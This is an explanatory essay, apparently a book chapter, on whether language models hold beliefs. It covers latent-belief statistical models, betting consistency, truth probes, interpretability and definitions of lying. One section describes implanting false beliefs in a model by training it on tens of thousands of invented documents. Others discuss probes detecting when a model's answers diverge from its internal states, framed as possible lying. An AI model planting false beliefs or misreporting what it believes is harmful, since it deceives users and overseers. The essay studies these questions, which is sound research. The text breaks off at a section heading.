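Their statistical model gives each case a hidden number z between 0 and 1, the language model's degree of belief that the patient is ill or that the player is a werewolf. Once z is fixed, the 16 answers are independent of one another, so z has to account for all the agreement between them. For each yes/no decision j, the chance of acting (aⱼ = 1) depends on z like this:

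logit Pr(aⱼ = 1 | z) = αⱼ + βⱼ logit(z), with βⱼ > 0

Here logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)) is the logarithm of the odds. A higher z makes the language model more likely to act, because β is positive. The threshold is the value of z at which it acts half the time, and β measures how sharply its behaviour changes around that value. The stated probability is assumed to vary randomly around z.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. The odds of acting are the ratio of the odds of z to the odds of the threshold, raised to the power β. Suppose the threshold for accepting a bet is 1/3, which is odds of 1 to 2, and β is 4. If z is 1/2, its odds are twice those of the threshold, so the odds of accepting are 2⁴ = 16 to 1, or about 94%. If z is 1/5, its odds are half those of the threshold, and the chance of accepting is about 6%. With β at 1, the two chances would be 67% and 33%, and knowing z would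 help much less in predicting the choice.

The restriction on β matters because a single number can encode any set of answers if we may decode it however we like. For example, the first 16 digits of z could list the 16 answers. Requiring the chance of acting to rise with z rules out such codes, much as the principle of charity rules out bizarre interpretations.

Smolin and Wilder used about four fifths of the cases to fit the thresholds and slopes. In each remaining case, they inferred z from the three probability reports and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z from the decisions and used it to predict the reports.

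### How well one number predicts

The predictions were scored with the concordance index, which measures how often they correctly order two cases that the language model answered differently. Guessing would score 0.5. The highly capable models scored between about 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60–90% of the variation in their answers. Less capable models did much worse, and the scores broadly rose with general capability.

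Predicting new kinds of question is a harder test. Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to two of the three framings, two of the three domains, or both, and predicted the answers in those left out. For example, they predicted bets about werewolves from threshold and error-cost decisions about patients and survey experiments. With no examples to fit, they used the threshold implied by the prompt, such as 1/3 for a bet at 2:1. For the strongest models, the predictions still ranked the answers almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60–80% of the variation. This is the best evidence in the study for attributing beliefs, because these predictions depend on what a degree of belief ought to lead an agent to do. Accuracy fell considerably for weaker models.

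Smolin and Wilder also gave each case two hidden numbers instead of one. If a model used one body of information to estimate probabilities and another to place bets, as a fragmentationist might suspect, the second number should have improved the predictions. It made almost no difference for any of the nine models.

In the best models, a single stated probability recovered over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers together, measured as concordance above chance. For these models and tasks, we can learn most of what there is to know about the belief by asking the model for a probability.

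Weak models stated less informative probabilities. They were also reluctant to bet, which was one of several framing effects where their thresholds differed between equivalent framings. The strongest models' thresholds were close to those in the instructions. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models have degrees of belief, but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities. If a model accepts a 2:1 bet only above 60%, we can still predict its choices once we know that threshold.

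### Reasoning that changes the belief

A model's reasoning varies from one run to the next, so two instances given the same case might come to believe different things. To measure this, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 write five separate passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain. The instructions did not yet ask for a number. They then started five new runs from each passage, and in each run the model stated a probability.

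Runs that began from the same passage of the model's earlier reasoning gave more similar probabilities, and differences between passages accounted for about half of the variance in the probabilities stated for a given case. For example, if a model's probabilities for one patient had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, starting every run from the same passage would reduce it to about 7 (10 × √0.5 ≈ 7.1).

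In a second version, Smolin and Wilder sampled 20 passages per case and asked all 16 questions after each one. An answer was generally easier to predict, sometimes much easier, from other answers that followed the same passage, but answers that followed a different passage still had real predictive value. The belief therefore seems to depend partly on the weights, which all instances share, and partly on what an instance has written. This supports attributing some beliefs to instances, although there is little variation to explain in cases where all the runs nearly agree. Neither of the two models was the strongest in the study, so the relative influence of the weights and the written text may differ in stronger models.

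The branching experiment also suggests a more innocent explanation for some disagreement between formats. The model's reasoning may differ by chance between fresh conversations, with each answer fitting the reasoning before it. We can check this by repeating each query. If the explanation is right, answers should vary within a format as well as between formats.

### What an interpretationist can conclude

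Lederman and Mahowald wanted an explanation in terms of beliefs to be accurate, powerful and tractable. In these three domains, such an explanation of the strongest models does well by each criterion. A simple rule predicts many decisions, including unfamiliar ones, from one number. An interpretationist has good reason to say that such a model believes a certain patient is probably ill. Smolin and Wilder claim only that this description is useful, and agree that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

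Every prompt contains the whole profile, so the model may just be working out how ill the patient sounds each time. An interpretationist can accept this and still say the model has a belief, because they think being disposed to reach and act on the same assessment across many questions is enough. But having the profile in the prompt limits what we can infer about remembered facts. A prompt about Lake Baikal doesn't contain the lakes' volumes, so the model has to retrieve them, and the reversal curse shows that the form of a question can affect what a model retrieves.

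Smolin and Wilder did not test remembered facts across open, true/false and multiple-choice questions. Liu and colleagues asked the same questions in such formats, but they measured how often models were right in all of them, not whether one hidden belief could predict the answers. A model could be coherent about patients whose records it has just read and still give conflicting answers about remembered facts, such as facts about lakes.

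The study also has narrower limits. Every unknown had two possible values, and each decision was a single choice rather than part of a longer task. Every bet was on the event, never against it, which makes it harder to separate a low degree of belief from a dislike of losing. Smolin and Wilder kept a case only if they could read all 16 of a model's answers automatically. That removed few cases for most models but 37% of the Werewolf games for Llama 3.1 70B. If the excluded cases confused the model, its remaining answers make it look more coherent than it is.

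### Acting against stated confidence

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, reached a much less favourable result with seven older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured each model's confidence about future events listed on the forecasting site Metaculus, then gave it the market's probability and asked it to bet in line with its beliefs. A model that thinks an event is 80% likely should bet that it will happen if the market's probability is 60%. Each model bet on the side its confidence favoured at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models did so less than half the time. Nearly all seven models had chosen the right side in the same task with a fair coin, so they seem to have understood how to bet.

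The models may have reasonably revised their estimates after seeing the market's figure, which would explain small bets but not bets on the wrong side. A model that compromises between its own estimate of 80% and the market's 60% ends up somewhere in between, so it should still bet that the event will happen.

Alternatively, the experimenters may not have measured the belief that guided the bet. One of their measures used the probabilities the network gave to a one-letter answer without reasoning first, and the branching experiment shows that reasoning can change what a model then states. However, the confidence the models stated in words also conflicted with their bets.

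A model usually bet on the same side whether its instructions told it to maximise its money or to use a more cautious utility function. Someone who saw only the bets might therefore have inferred fairly coherent beliefs, but not the ones the model stated. This looks like an access table with one row for stating confidence and another for betting. Adding a second hidden number should reveal such a pattern, but it revealed none in the newer models that Smolin and Wilder tested.

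Pal and colleagues ran two further experiments without assuming any particular threshold. In one, models could search for the answer to a trivia question if they were unsure. In the other, a user told them their answer was wrong. A consistent model should search more, and change its answer more often, when its confidence is lower. Most models did so to a moderate degree, but for some combinations of model and measure, confidence was unrelated to searching.

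Pal and colleagues think their results may partly reflect how they measured confidence, and that models may also have no fixed confidence that guides their actions. They found that better calibration, meaning a closer match between confidence and accuracy, barely predicted more consistent action. Better task performance predicted it moderately, which fits the trend in Smolin and Wilder's results. The two studies have no models in common, so we can't tell how much of the difference in results comes from progress between model generations and how much from the tasks.

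A model may have a belief and still fail to act well on it. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models often state useful confidence levels but keep answering when wrong answers carry heavy penalties. They would have scored better by following a simple rule for abstaining based on their stated confidence. An interpretationist could say that these models know how unsure they are but have a strong desire to answer, or a habit of doing so.

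These results and Kumaran's finding that stated confidence predicts later abstention can both be true if a model abstains on the answers it is least sure of but hardly abstains more often when the penalty goes up. In Kumaran's experiments, the probabilities that the network gave to its answers were more closely tied to whether the answers were right than its stated confidence was. Someone who wants to know how strongly a model believes its answer may therefore get two figures that measure different things.

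### Decisions that contain extra information

The medical experiment by Yamin and colleagues required a model's decisions to be predictable and to add no information about the diagnosis beyond the model's stated probability. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, but the patients it then diagnoses with the disease have it far more often than the rest. The model must have used information about the patients that its 30% estimate left out.

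All 16 combinations of four models and four diagnostic tasks failed a statistical test of this condition, but by very different amounts. Adding the decision to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, and by about 15% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. Yamin and colleagues also tested whether choices shifted in a consistent direction as the stated probability rose. The choices clearly did so in nine combinations and clearly did not in one. The other six results were compatible with a weak relationship at most.

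Smolin and Wilder applied the first condition to their inferred z instead of the stated probability and found only small violations in highly capable models. The two studies therefore agree fairly well, since in both, a strong model's stated probability is a good but incomplete summary of what guides its decisions.

Yamin and colleagues prove that passing both of their tests is equivalent to behaving, in the cases tested, like some nearly rational agent who holds the belief the model states. Passing would not prove that the model itself holds that belief. A sufficiently sophisticated model that misreports its beliefs might also pass, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use such tests to detect lies.

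### Probabilities that do not fit together

A model can also act in line with its stated probabilities when they are inconsistent with each other. Suppose it gives a patient a 20% chance of heart disease and a 50% chance of exercising. If it then puts the chance of disease at 20% for a patient who exercises and 40% for one who doesn't, its overall figure should have been 30%. Yamin and colleagues tested for errors of this kind and found that the language models' errors were typically much larger than those of a statistical model trained on the real data. Models that did well on the tests of decisions did not always do well on this one.

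*From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that probabilities gathered in separate conversations often break basic rules, such as the rule that the chances of all possible outcomes must add up to 1. Stronger models mostly obeyed the rules when they gave all their probabilities in one conversation. But they may have kept their later answers consistent with the earlier ones they could see, so this consistency is weaker evidence of a belief that existed before the first question.

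These results need not conflict with the high scores in Smolin and Wilder's study, because a model can break the rules of probability and still be very predictable. Suppose a model overstates every chance by 10 points. It gives a patient a 35% chance of being ill and an 85% chance of being healthy, which add up to 120%. It could still rank all the patients correctly, and we could predict its decisions from its figures once we had learned its thresholds. But we lose precision, because there may be a fact about which of two patients the model thinks is more likely to be ill, but none about whether its degree of belief is 25% or 35%.

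In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) measured how far models depart from Bayes' theorem when they change their probabilities in response to new evidence. The theorem determines what the new probability should be, given the old one and how likely the evidence is under each hypothesis. Some ways of having a model take in evidence produced nearly Bayesian updates, while others produced what looked like a learned rule of thumb. Surprisingly, the rule of thumb often led to better performance on the task.

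For example, suppose a model gives a patient a 20% chance of having a disease, and puts the rate of positive test results at 80% for people with the disease and 10% for people without it. After a positive result, Bayes' theorem requires a probability of 0.16/(0.16 + 0.08), or about 67%. If the model instead gives 50%, its answers don't fit one coherent set of probabilities. But if the test is really positive for 20% of healthy people, 50% is correct, and the model's response to the result is more accurate than the 10% figure it stated. An interpreter would have to decide whether to attribute to the model the belief it states about the test or the one its response implies.

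Longer tasks give such problems more chances to appear. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' belief updates were roughly Bayesian early in a game but became less so as the game went on. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models overreacted to new data, and their beliefs moved most at the first step. Smolin and Wilder used single-shot decisions, so they could not have observed either pattern.

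### How firmly a model holds a belief

Two believers can give the same probability and still differ in how readily they would change it. Suppose one person has seen a coin land heads once in two tosses, and another has seen it land heads 20 times in 40. If neither had any initial reason to favour a particular bias, the probability they should give to heads on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2), where k is the number of heads seen in n tosses. This is 50% for both. If the next toss is heads, the first person should move to 60% and the second only to about 51%.

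*Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a belief's content, which is the current prediction, from its weight, which is how much new evidence that prediction can withstand. Li and colleagues gave nine open models, with 8 to 397 billion parameters, evidence about a coin. Some prompts listed every toss, and others gave only the totals. They then added new tosses and measured how much the model's answer still depended on the old evidence. For an ideal reasoner, 64 old tosses count four times as much as 16 new ones, whether the old tosses are listed or summarized.

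The weight these models gave to earlier tosses depended greatly on how the tosses were presented. Depending on the model, a record of 64 tosses counted as much as 20 to 53 new tosses, and a summary of 64 tosses counted as much as 9 to 151. Larger models were no closer to 64 than smaller ones. The weight also depended on the question. In the largest model, a summary of 64 tosses counted as much as 25 new tosses when the question was about the next toss, but only 9 when it was about the expected number of heads in the next hundred.

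In the smaller models, even the content depended on the form of the question. After a record of 64 tosses, the probability Llama-3.1-8B gave to heads as the next item in the sequence rose by about 7 percentage points for every 10-point rise in the share of heads, but its estimate of the number of heads in the next hundred tosses hardly changed. Li and colleagues comment that their smaller models have at best one degree of belief for each way of asking, whereas Smolin and Wilder found a single one in strong models.

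The results differ partly because Smolin and Wilder told models to reason before every answer, while Li and colleagues mostly had them answer at once. When three of the larger models reasoned first, they wrote out the totals and used them, and they weighted 64 tosses as if there were between 58 and 67, whether they were given a summary or a record. Of the three commercial systems in the study, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave a summary only 55–73% of the weight of a record.

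Even so, Li and colleagues identify something that Smolin and Wilder's z leaves out, which is how the model will respond to new evidence. If an interpretationist says that a model believes something to degree 0.7, that should help predict both its present decisions and its response to evidence. If the response depends on which question the model is asked, there may be a definite fact about its degree of belief but no definite fact about how firmly it holds that belief. Smolin and Wilder could test this by adding the same new symptom to cases with equal values of z and checking whether all the answers shift together.

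### The Baikal model

The researcher could adapt Smolin and Wilder's method to Lake Baikal by asking the model to compare several hundred other pairs of lakes in the same five query formats. She would then have a reason, independent of the disputed answers, to trust one format over another.

Suppose the other comparisons show that the model marks a statement as true only when its degree of belief is above about 80%, and that it has similar thresholds in the multiple-choice and betting formats. Suppose also that β is 8, so its answers switch fairly sharply around each threshold. If its degree of belief that Baikal holds more is 70%, the formula gives it a 99% chance of answering "False". The open answer, the stated probability and the three answers against Baikal would then all fit that one degree of belief.

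If the threshold for true/false items is 50%, a model with a 70% degree of belief should answer "False" only about one time in a thousand. One hidden number would then fit the Baikal answers badly. If the other comparisons show the same difference between producing answers and judging them, a second number should improve the predictions, and the two-row access table would be the better description. If neither one number nor two can predict held-back answers about lake volumes, an interpretationist should say that the model has no beliefs about which lakes hold more water, although it may still believe that they are all lakes.

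## Can a model's internal representations settle the question?

Smolin and Wilder inferred a degree of belief from a model's answers without checking whether anything inside the network corresponds to it. A representationalist, who thinks belief requires a suitable internal state, would look inside the network first and might find one definite belief there even if the model's answers conflict. For example, the network might represent Baikal as holding more water, whatever the query format, but still answer "False" because of a separate tendency to reject surprising statements.

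Internal representations offer the best reply to the claim that no fact settles which of a model's answers is its belief. Defending the view that the model has one belief requires a reason, independent of the answers, to trust one question format over another. An internal state could provide that reason. Researchers can also inspect and change every number in an open network, which no psychologist can do with a brain.

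### How a probe works

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads information from a model's activations. To build one for truth, researchers give the model many statements that they know to be true or false. They record the activations for each statement, often at its last token in one of the network's middle layers, and find the weights that best separate the two groups. A common kind of probe computes

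P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), with s = w·h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The weights define what researchers call a truth direction in the space of activations. The probe assigns higher probabilities to statements whose activations lie further along this direction. Its only input is the activations, not the words of the statement. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to working out from a brain scan whether someone believes the claim she is thinking about.

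A toy network with only two activations illustrates the idea, though real networks have thousands. Suppose "Paris is in France" produces the activations (4, 1), "Penguins can fly" produces (1, 3), and other truths and falsehoods follow the same pattern. Training the probe might then give weights w = (1, −1) and bias b = 0, so the score s is the first activation minus the second. The two statements score 3 and −2, which the probe converts to 95% and 12% probabilities of being true. If "Lake Baikal holds more water than the Great Lakes" produces (3, 2), it scores 1 and the probe gives it 73%. But the same statement inside a true/false item might produce (2, 3), which scores −1 and gets 27%. In that case, the conflict between formats also exists inside the network.

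### Four conditions for a belief-like representation

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that a representation should meet to count as belief-like, all of them matters of degree. The first is accuracy. The readings should be mostly correct on questions where we expect the model to know the answer, because otherwise the representation couldn't help explain why the model does so well. But accuracy alone is not enough. One early probe did well on a dataset without negations, but when Herrmann and Levinstein added statements such as "Penguins cannot fly", its accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Many other properties, such as being true and easy to verify online, also coincide with truth on any usable dataset.

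Format disagreement creates a special version of this problem. Researchers train probes on easy facts, where a model's open answers agree with its true/false verdicts. A probe that tracked the open answers would therefore do as well in training as one that tracked the verdicts. The two probes would give different readings only on questions like the one about Baikal, where the researcher doesn't know which reading to count as correct.

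Coherence requires similar readings for sentences that mean the same, such as "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", and sensible readings for negations and combinations of sentences. A state that favours Baikal in one format and the Great Lakes in another fails this condition for that proposition. Representationalists hope to find a state that stays the same while the model's answers change, which would meet the condition.

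Herrmann and Levinstein also ask for uniformity, meaning that one method of reading beliefs from a model's internal representations should work across subjects, from cities to numbers. We can extend this requirement to query formats. If a researcher has to train a new probe for each format, there is no obvious reason to think the probes all measure the same thing.

The remaining condition, use, is that the model relies on the representation to determine its output. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper. A researcher could alter the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" to resemble those for a falsehood. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation.

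When a model's answers conflict, it is hard for one state to meet both the coherence condition and the use condition. If a state favours Baikal when the model answers "False", something else must be producing that answer. A representationalist can accept this, because beliefs never determine behaviour alone. But she then has to find the other factor, such as a bias against surprising statements, and show that removing it changes the answer to "True". Otherwise, the state she has found guides only some of the model's answers.

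### Probes that disagree with answers

By 2023 several studies had found that probes of models' activations were slightly more accurate than the models' own answers, and some researchers concluded that the models were in effect lying. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) examined this gap in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both now long obsolete. In one example, a model asked whether Sting is a police officer favoured "yes", while a probe favoured "no". On a set of true and false claims, GPT-J's answers were right 50.4% of the time and the probe's 71.0%. On science questions the figures were much closer, at 84.1% and 88.6%.

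Outside the set of true and false claims, the probe and the model's answer rarely disagreed when both were confident, and most disagreements arose when one of them was unsure. In four of six comparisons, a weighted average of the two was more accurate than either alone, which suggests that each contained information the other lacked. This fits poorly with the idea that the probe had found the model's real belief and the answers distorted it. The probes had also been trained on many examples, while the models had answered without such training. After similar training, GPT2-XL's answers beat the probe on two of the three datasets.

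### Does one truth direction work everywhere?

Later studies tested whether a probe trained on one kind of statement works on others. Many report AUROC, the chance that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect from the fourth layer on, but in layers 4 to 10 they scored about 0 on negated facts, almost always ranking false statements above true ones. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. Herrmann and Levinstein allow for such cases, since a theory of where to look for each kind of sentence could still give us a uniform method.

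*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares probes with classifiers that use only the wording of a statement. On most truth datasets, the wording-only classifiers do little better than chance, so a successful probe must be using more than the wording. But probes can fail when the wording changes. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark trained probes on statements that one number is larger than another and tested them on statements that one is smaller. The probe was right 7% of the time in Llama-2-13B and 55% in Llama-2-70B. The wording-only classifier scored 0%, presumably because it had learned that true statements start with large numbers. A probe that made the same mistake would give opposite readings for equivalent statements such as "Baikal holds more than the Great Lakes" and "the Great Lakes hold less than Baikal".

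There is also better evidence for a general truth direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements also worked on pairs of statements joined by "and" and, somewhat less well, on pairs joined by "or". *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any of five types of truth worked on the other four. These probes failed on false statements that flatter a user, and a probe trained on another type of lie scored only about 0.28 on ordinary truths. Training on all the types together produced a direction that worked for all of them.

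Conversations are a harder setting. *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that probes trained on plain statements did quite well on short conversations ending in a lie, but very poorly on longer ones in which the lie came earlier.

A probe can fail in a new setting because the researcher is looking in the wrong place, so these failures don't show that the models lack beliefs. The direction that worked for all types is the most encouraging result for representationalists. But the narrower probes were also nearly perfect on their own data, so we can't use a good fit in training to decide which direction to trust elsewhere. None of these results shows a probe reading that stays the same while a model gives conflicting answers about one proposition.

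### Facts that researchers implant

Another approach is to give a model a belief deliberately and test how the model uses it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Their main method was to train the model on 40,000 invented documents in which the claim was true, mixed with ordinary web text. They compared this with stating the claim in the model's instructions and with editing the weights directly. They then measured belief depth. They count a belief as deep if it affects related tasks, survives challenges, and has internal representations like those of genuine knowledge.

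The models trained on documents usually did well on all three measures when the claim was plausible. They acted on the implanted claims in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven, and often defended the claims through four rounds of debate with another model. Extra reasoning had little effect. After learning the cake claim, Qwen3-32B noted that 350°F is common advice but still chose 450°F.

Claims that contradict basic science were less stable. A model that had learned that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. We know the origin of this format disagreement unusually well, since the model learned the inverse cube law from the documents and the inverse square law from its original training. But this doesn't tell us which of the two answers is the model's belief.

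The probes did not settle such cases either. Slocum and colleagues trained a standard probe on 200 true and false answers to multiple-choice questions. For most claims, it classified the implanted falsehood as true and the original fact as false, both in models trained on documents and in models that had only received instructions. But the instructed models often gave up the claim under pressure, and Slocum and colleagues trusted this behaviour over the standard probe, concluding that the models' underlying belief had not changed.

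They also built a stricter probe for a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, by searching for any direction that would separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They trained it on 59 subjects at a time and tested it on the one left out. This probe detected most of the falsehoods, but in models trained on documents it missed all the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

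So one probe can group an implanted claim with truths while a stricter one separates it from them. Slocum and colleagues warn that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves the claim. Their invented documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the stricter probe may have relied on traces of that wording. We have to consider what the model's internal states do in order to decide which difference matters.

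### States that influence the answer

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B factual questions and added a false suggestion, such as that Fiat made a car actually made by Nissan. While the model reasoned, they copied its activations into a second run of the same model, set up to describe them. They measured how often the descriptions mentioned each answer and subtracted the false answer's share from the true answer's.

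In Gemma, the median difference fell from 0.45 when the prompt contained no suggestion to −0.35 when it asserted the false answer. In Llama, it fell from 0.61 to 0.21. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues then amplified the activations for whichever answer the model had not chosen. The relative probability of the two answers moved in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance, depending on the model, the task and the answer. Such a shift doesn't always change the answer, but it is good evidence that these states influence what the model writes.

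It's less clear that the states are beliefs. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues count an emerging representation of Fiat as a belief about who made the car, but a model might also represent Fiat while rejecting the suggestion. Mentioning the wrong answer in a neutral sentence, such as "Ankara is a city" before a question about the capital of Afghanistan, reduced Gemma's median difference from 0.45 to 0.34. Asserting the wrong answer reduced it much more, so the measure doesn't only reflect which words the model has recently read. Even if these states are beliefs, they change with the prompt, so they are poor candidates for one fixed belief behind all the answers.

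### Bananas and the book

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Anthropic researchers Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) asked one of the company's older models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to say yes or no to the claim that a banana's colour is yellow. They found that some attention heads responded when the stated colour suited a banana, and others responded when it didn't. They had expected the model to work out the colour first and then compare it with the word in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

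To confirm this, they weakened a representation of "yellow" in the input to these heads and strengthened one of "red". The model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No", although the text still contained the word "yellow". The same heads seemed to check sums. For 18 + 5 = 23, the model apparently detected that 18 and 23 differ by five, without first calculating the total.

In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the model represented 1945 as the correct answer, and attention heads used this representation to find the letter B. Kamath and colleagues could change which letter the model chose by moving the "correct answer" representation to another option. They couldn't fully trace how the model had identified 1945 as correct.

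The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"* reports that Claude uses one mechanism to know that bananas are yellow and another to confirm that the sentence "Bananas are yellow" is true, and that the two aren't connected. The finding became better known through a comparison by Josh Batson, one of the researchers. In remarks to MIT Technology Review, which the article quotes, he imagines a book that calls pizza the best food on page five and pasta the best on page 17. He says it makes no sense to ask which one the book really thinks is best, because it's a book.

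Anthropic's technical report is more cautious. It traced only the yes/no question about bananas, but it concludes, partly from other researchers' work on open models, that models have distinct mechanisms for producing answers and for checking them. However, the attention heads that do the checking draw on the model's representation of bananas, so they are not isolated from what else the model has learned about bananas.

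Separate mechanisms don't by themselves show separate beliefs. A person may recall a name in one way and recognise it in another, and we still credit her with one belief about whose name it is. Counting beliefs by mechanism would also lump different beliefs together, since the same attention heads check claims about bananas and about sums. Batson's comparison to a book also overstates the case, because a model's answers mostly agree with one another, while nothing in a book makes page 17 agree with page five. In strong models, a single inferred number even predicts many decisions.

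The finding weakens the case for a single hidden belief when answers conflict, because a model that produces and checks answers by partly separate routes need not contain any one state that both routes depend on. Researchers usually read a truth probe just after the model has processed a complete statement, so the probe may pick up the result of checking that statement and miss whatever would produce an answer to an open question. If so, giving the model a statement to process is another way of querying it, alongside asking an open question.

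### What interpretation still has to do

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, sets out a programme for explaining AI systems by their beliefs, goals and other attitudes to propositions. We need to identify whole propositions, not just active concepts, because the concepts "kill" and "humans" occur both in an instruction to kill humans and in an instruction not to. We also need to know whether the system believes a proposition, wants it to be true or is only supposing it. Chalmers's long-term goal is a "thought logging" system that records the most important attitudes as they occur. For a chess program, the log might list the goal of winning, a judgment that a certain move has an 80% chance of winning, and the goal of making that move.

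Existing methods are far from settling the question. Standard probes need a separate classifier for each proposition, and researchers have to know the truth in advance to train them. Researchers have also edited a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but when given "Rome has a tower called", the edited model doesn't supply the tower's name. Chalmers concludes that the edit doesn't reveal a robust representation of the proposition.

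Even a complete description of the network would need interpreting. Chalmers presents his programme as a version of Lewis's radical interpretation in which the interpreter starts from the network's weights, activations and history instead of the physical facts about a person. To infer beliefs from these, the interpreter needs a theory of what gives a state its content. Most theories appeal to what information the state carries about the world, how the system uses the state, or both. Chalmers says that no complete theory exists yet and that theories based on use often leave the content indeterminate.

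Chalmers also thinks there are several notions of belief, so some disputes about which one is real belief are only verbal. When a model's answer depends on the prompt, he suggests treating the case like Schwitzgebel's in-between believing, perhaps with beliefs relative to a context. So although he hopes to log a system's thoughts, he doesn't expect to find a stable belief behind every set of answers.

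An interpretationist will say that choosing which internal state counts as the belief is an act of interpretation. Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions support this. The two compare their accuracy condition to the principle of charity and note that Davidson and Lewis also required coherence. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement because it makes the representation useful to us. Someone who applies these conditions looks for the attribution that makes best sense of the model, and uses activations as additional evidence.

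A representationalist can answer that people also needed judgment to decide what thermometers measure, yet temperature is a real property. Once a thermometer has proved reliable, we can trust it over our feeling that a room is cold. Likewise, if a probe met all four conditions on thousands of undisputed questions, we could trust it over a model's answer to a disputed one. This seems right, so the need for interpretation doesn't by itself make belief indeterminate.

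However, we trust thermometers partly because those that agree in easy cases also agree in hard ones. Truth probes that do equally well on simple facts often disagree on harder cases, such as negations, comparisons and implanted claims. As long as they disagree, choosing a probe raises the same problem as choosing a query format.

### The Baikal model

Suppose the researcher can examine the invented model's network. She trains a probe on several hundred other lake comparisons in all five query formats, keeping only those on which the model's answers agree. She checks that the probe can handle negations and "holds less than", and then applies it to the Baikal comparison in each format.

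The reading might be about 70% in every format. Changing the underlying state might also change the open answer and the stated probability, and suppressing a separate bias against surprising statements might turn "False" into "True". The representationalist would then have a strong case that the model believes to degree 0.7 that Baikal holds more. Interpretationists who take internal evidence into account could agree, because attributing the pro-Baikal belief would explain the results better than attributing its rival.

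But the reading might be 73% when the model has just written its open answer and 27% when it judges the true/false item, and each state might control only its own answer. The researcher would then have found an internal basis for the two-row access table, but no single belief that explains both rows. A representationalist could say that the model has two conflicting beliefs, or that neither state is coherent enough to be a belief.

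If two probes do equally well on every undisputed comparison but disagree about Baikal, and interventions don't favour either, the internal evidence doesn't settle the question. The model can still have a definite belief that Baikal is a lake, as long as both probes agree on that and the state they read guides its answers in all five formats.

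## Lying and honesty without a single belief

If neither a model's answers nor its activations single out one belief, it is unclear when the model is lying. A speaker lies when what she asserts doesn't match what she believes, so anyone who reports how often a model lies must first decide what it believes. Researchers already publish lying rates, and they need a rule for deciding what a model believes when its answers conflict.

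### What a lie is

Most philosophers start from a definition on which someone lies if she asserts something she believes to be false and intends her listener to believe it. Philosophers dispute whether the intention is necessary. A defendant who denies a theft that the whole courtroom has watched on film may expect nobody to believe him, but many people would still say he is lying. The definition doesn't require the statement to be false. If a student thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia and tells a rival it is Canberra to mislead him, she has lied, even though what she said is true.

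Honesty requires more than not lying. *Truthful AI* (2021), a proposal by Owain Evans and colleagues for standards of AI speech, defines an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it doesn't believe. A person might tell a friend that a restaurant is open when she has no idea whether it is. She hasn't lied, because she doesn't believe it is closed, but she hasn't been honest by this definition either.

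Both definitions contain the word "believe", so each view of belief causes a different problem for them. If there is no fact about whether a model believes a statement, there may be no fact about whether it lies in denying it. If the model is in between believing the statement and not believing it, its denial would be in between a lie and not a lie. Stalnaker's rule for divided believers has an odder result, because a divided model would believe both that Baikal holds more water and that it doesn't. Whichever it asserted, it would believe the assertion and also believe it to be false.

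A speaker also has to assert something in order to lie. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models never do. "A bat is stuck in the window" can be about an animal or a piece of sports equipment, and the speaker's intention settles which. They argue that models lack such intentions, so their sentences have no literal meaning and can't be lies. Part of their case is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever meaning is relevant. That is true of the vector that enters the network, but later layers alter it using the surrounding words, so the network can distinguish the two meanings. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that any set of vectors can be interpreted in endless ways, but one could say the same of patterns of firing in a brain. If their conclusion is still right, a model can't lie even when it always gives the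 same answer to a question.

### How MASK counts lies

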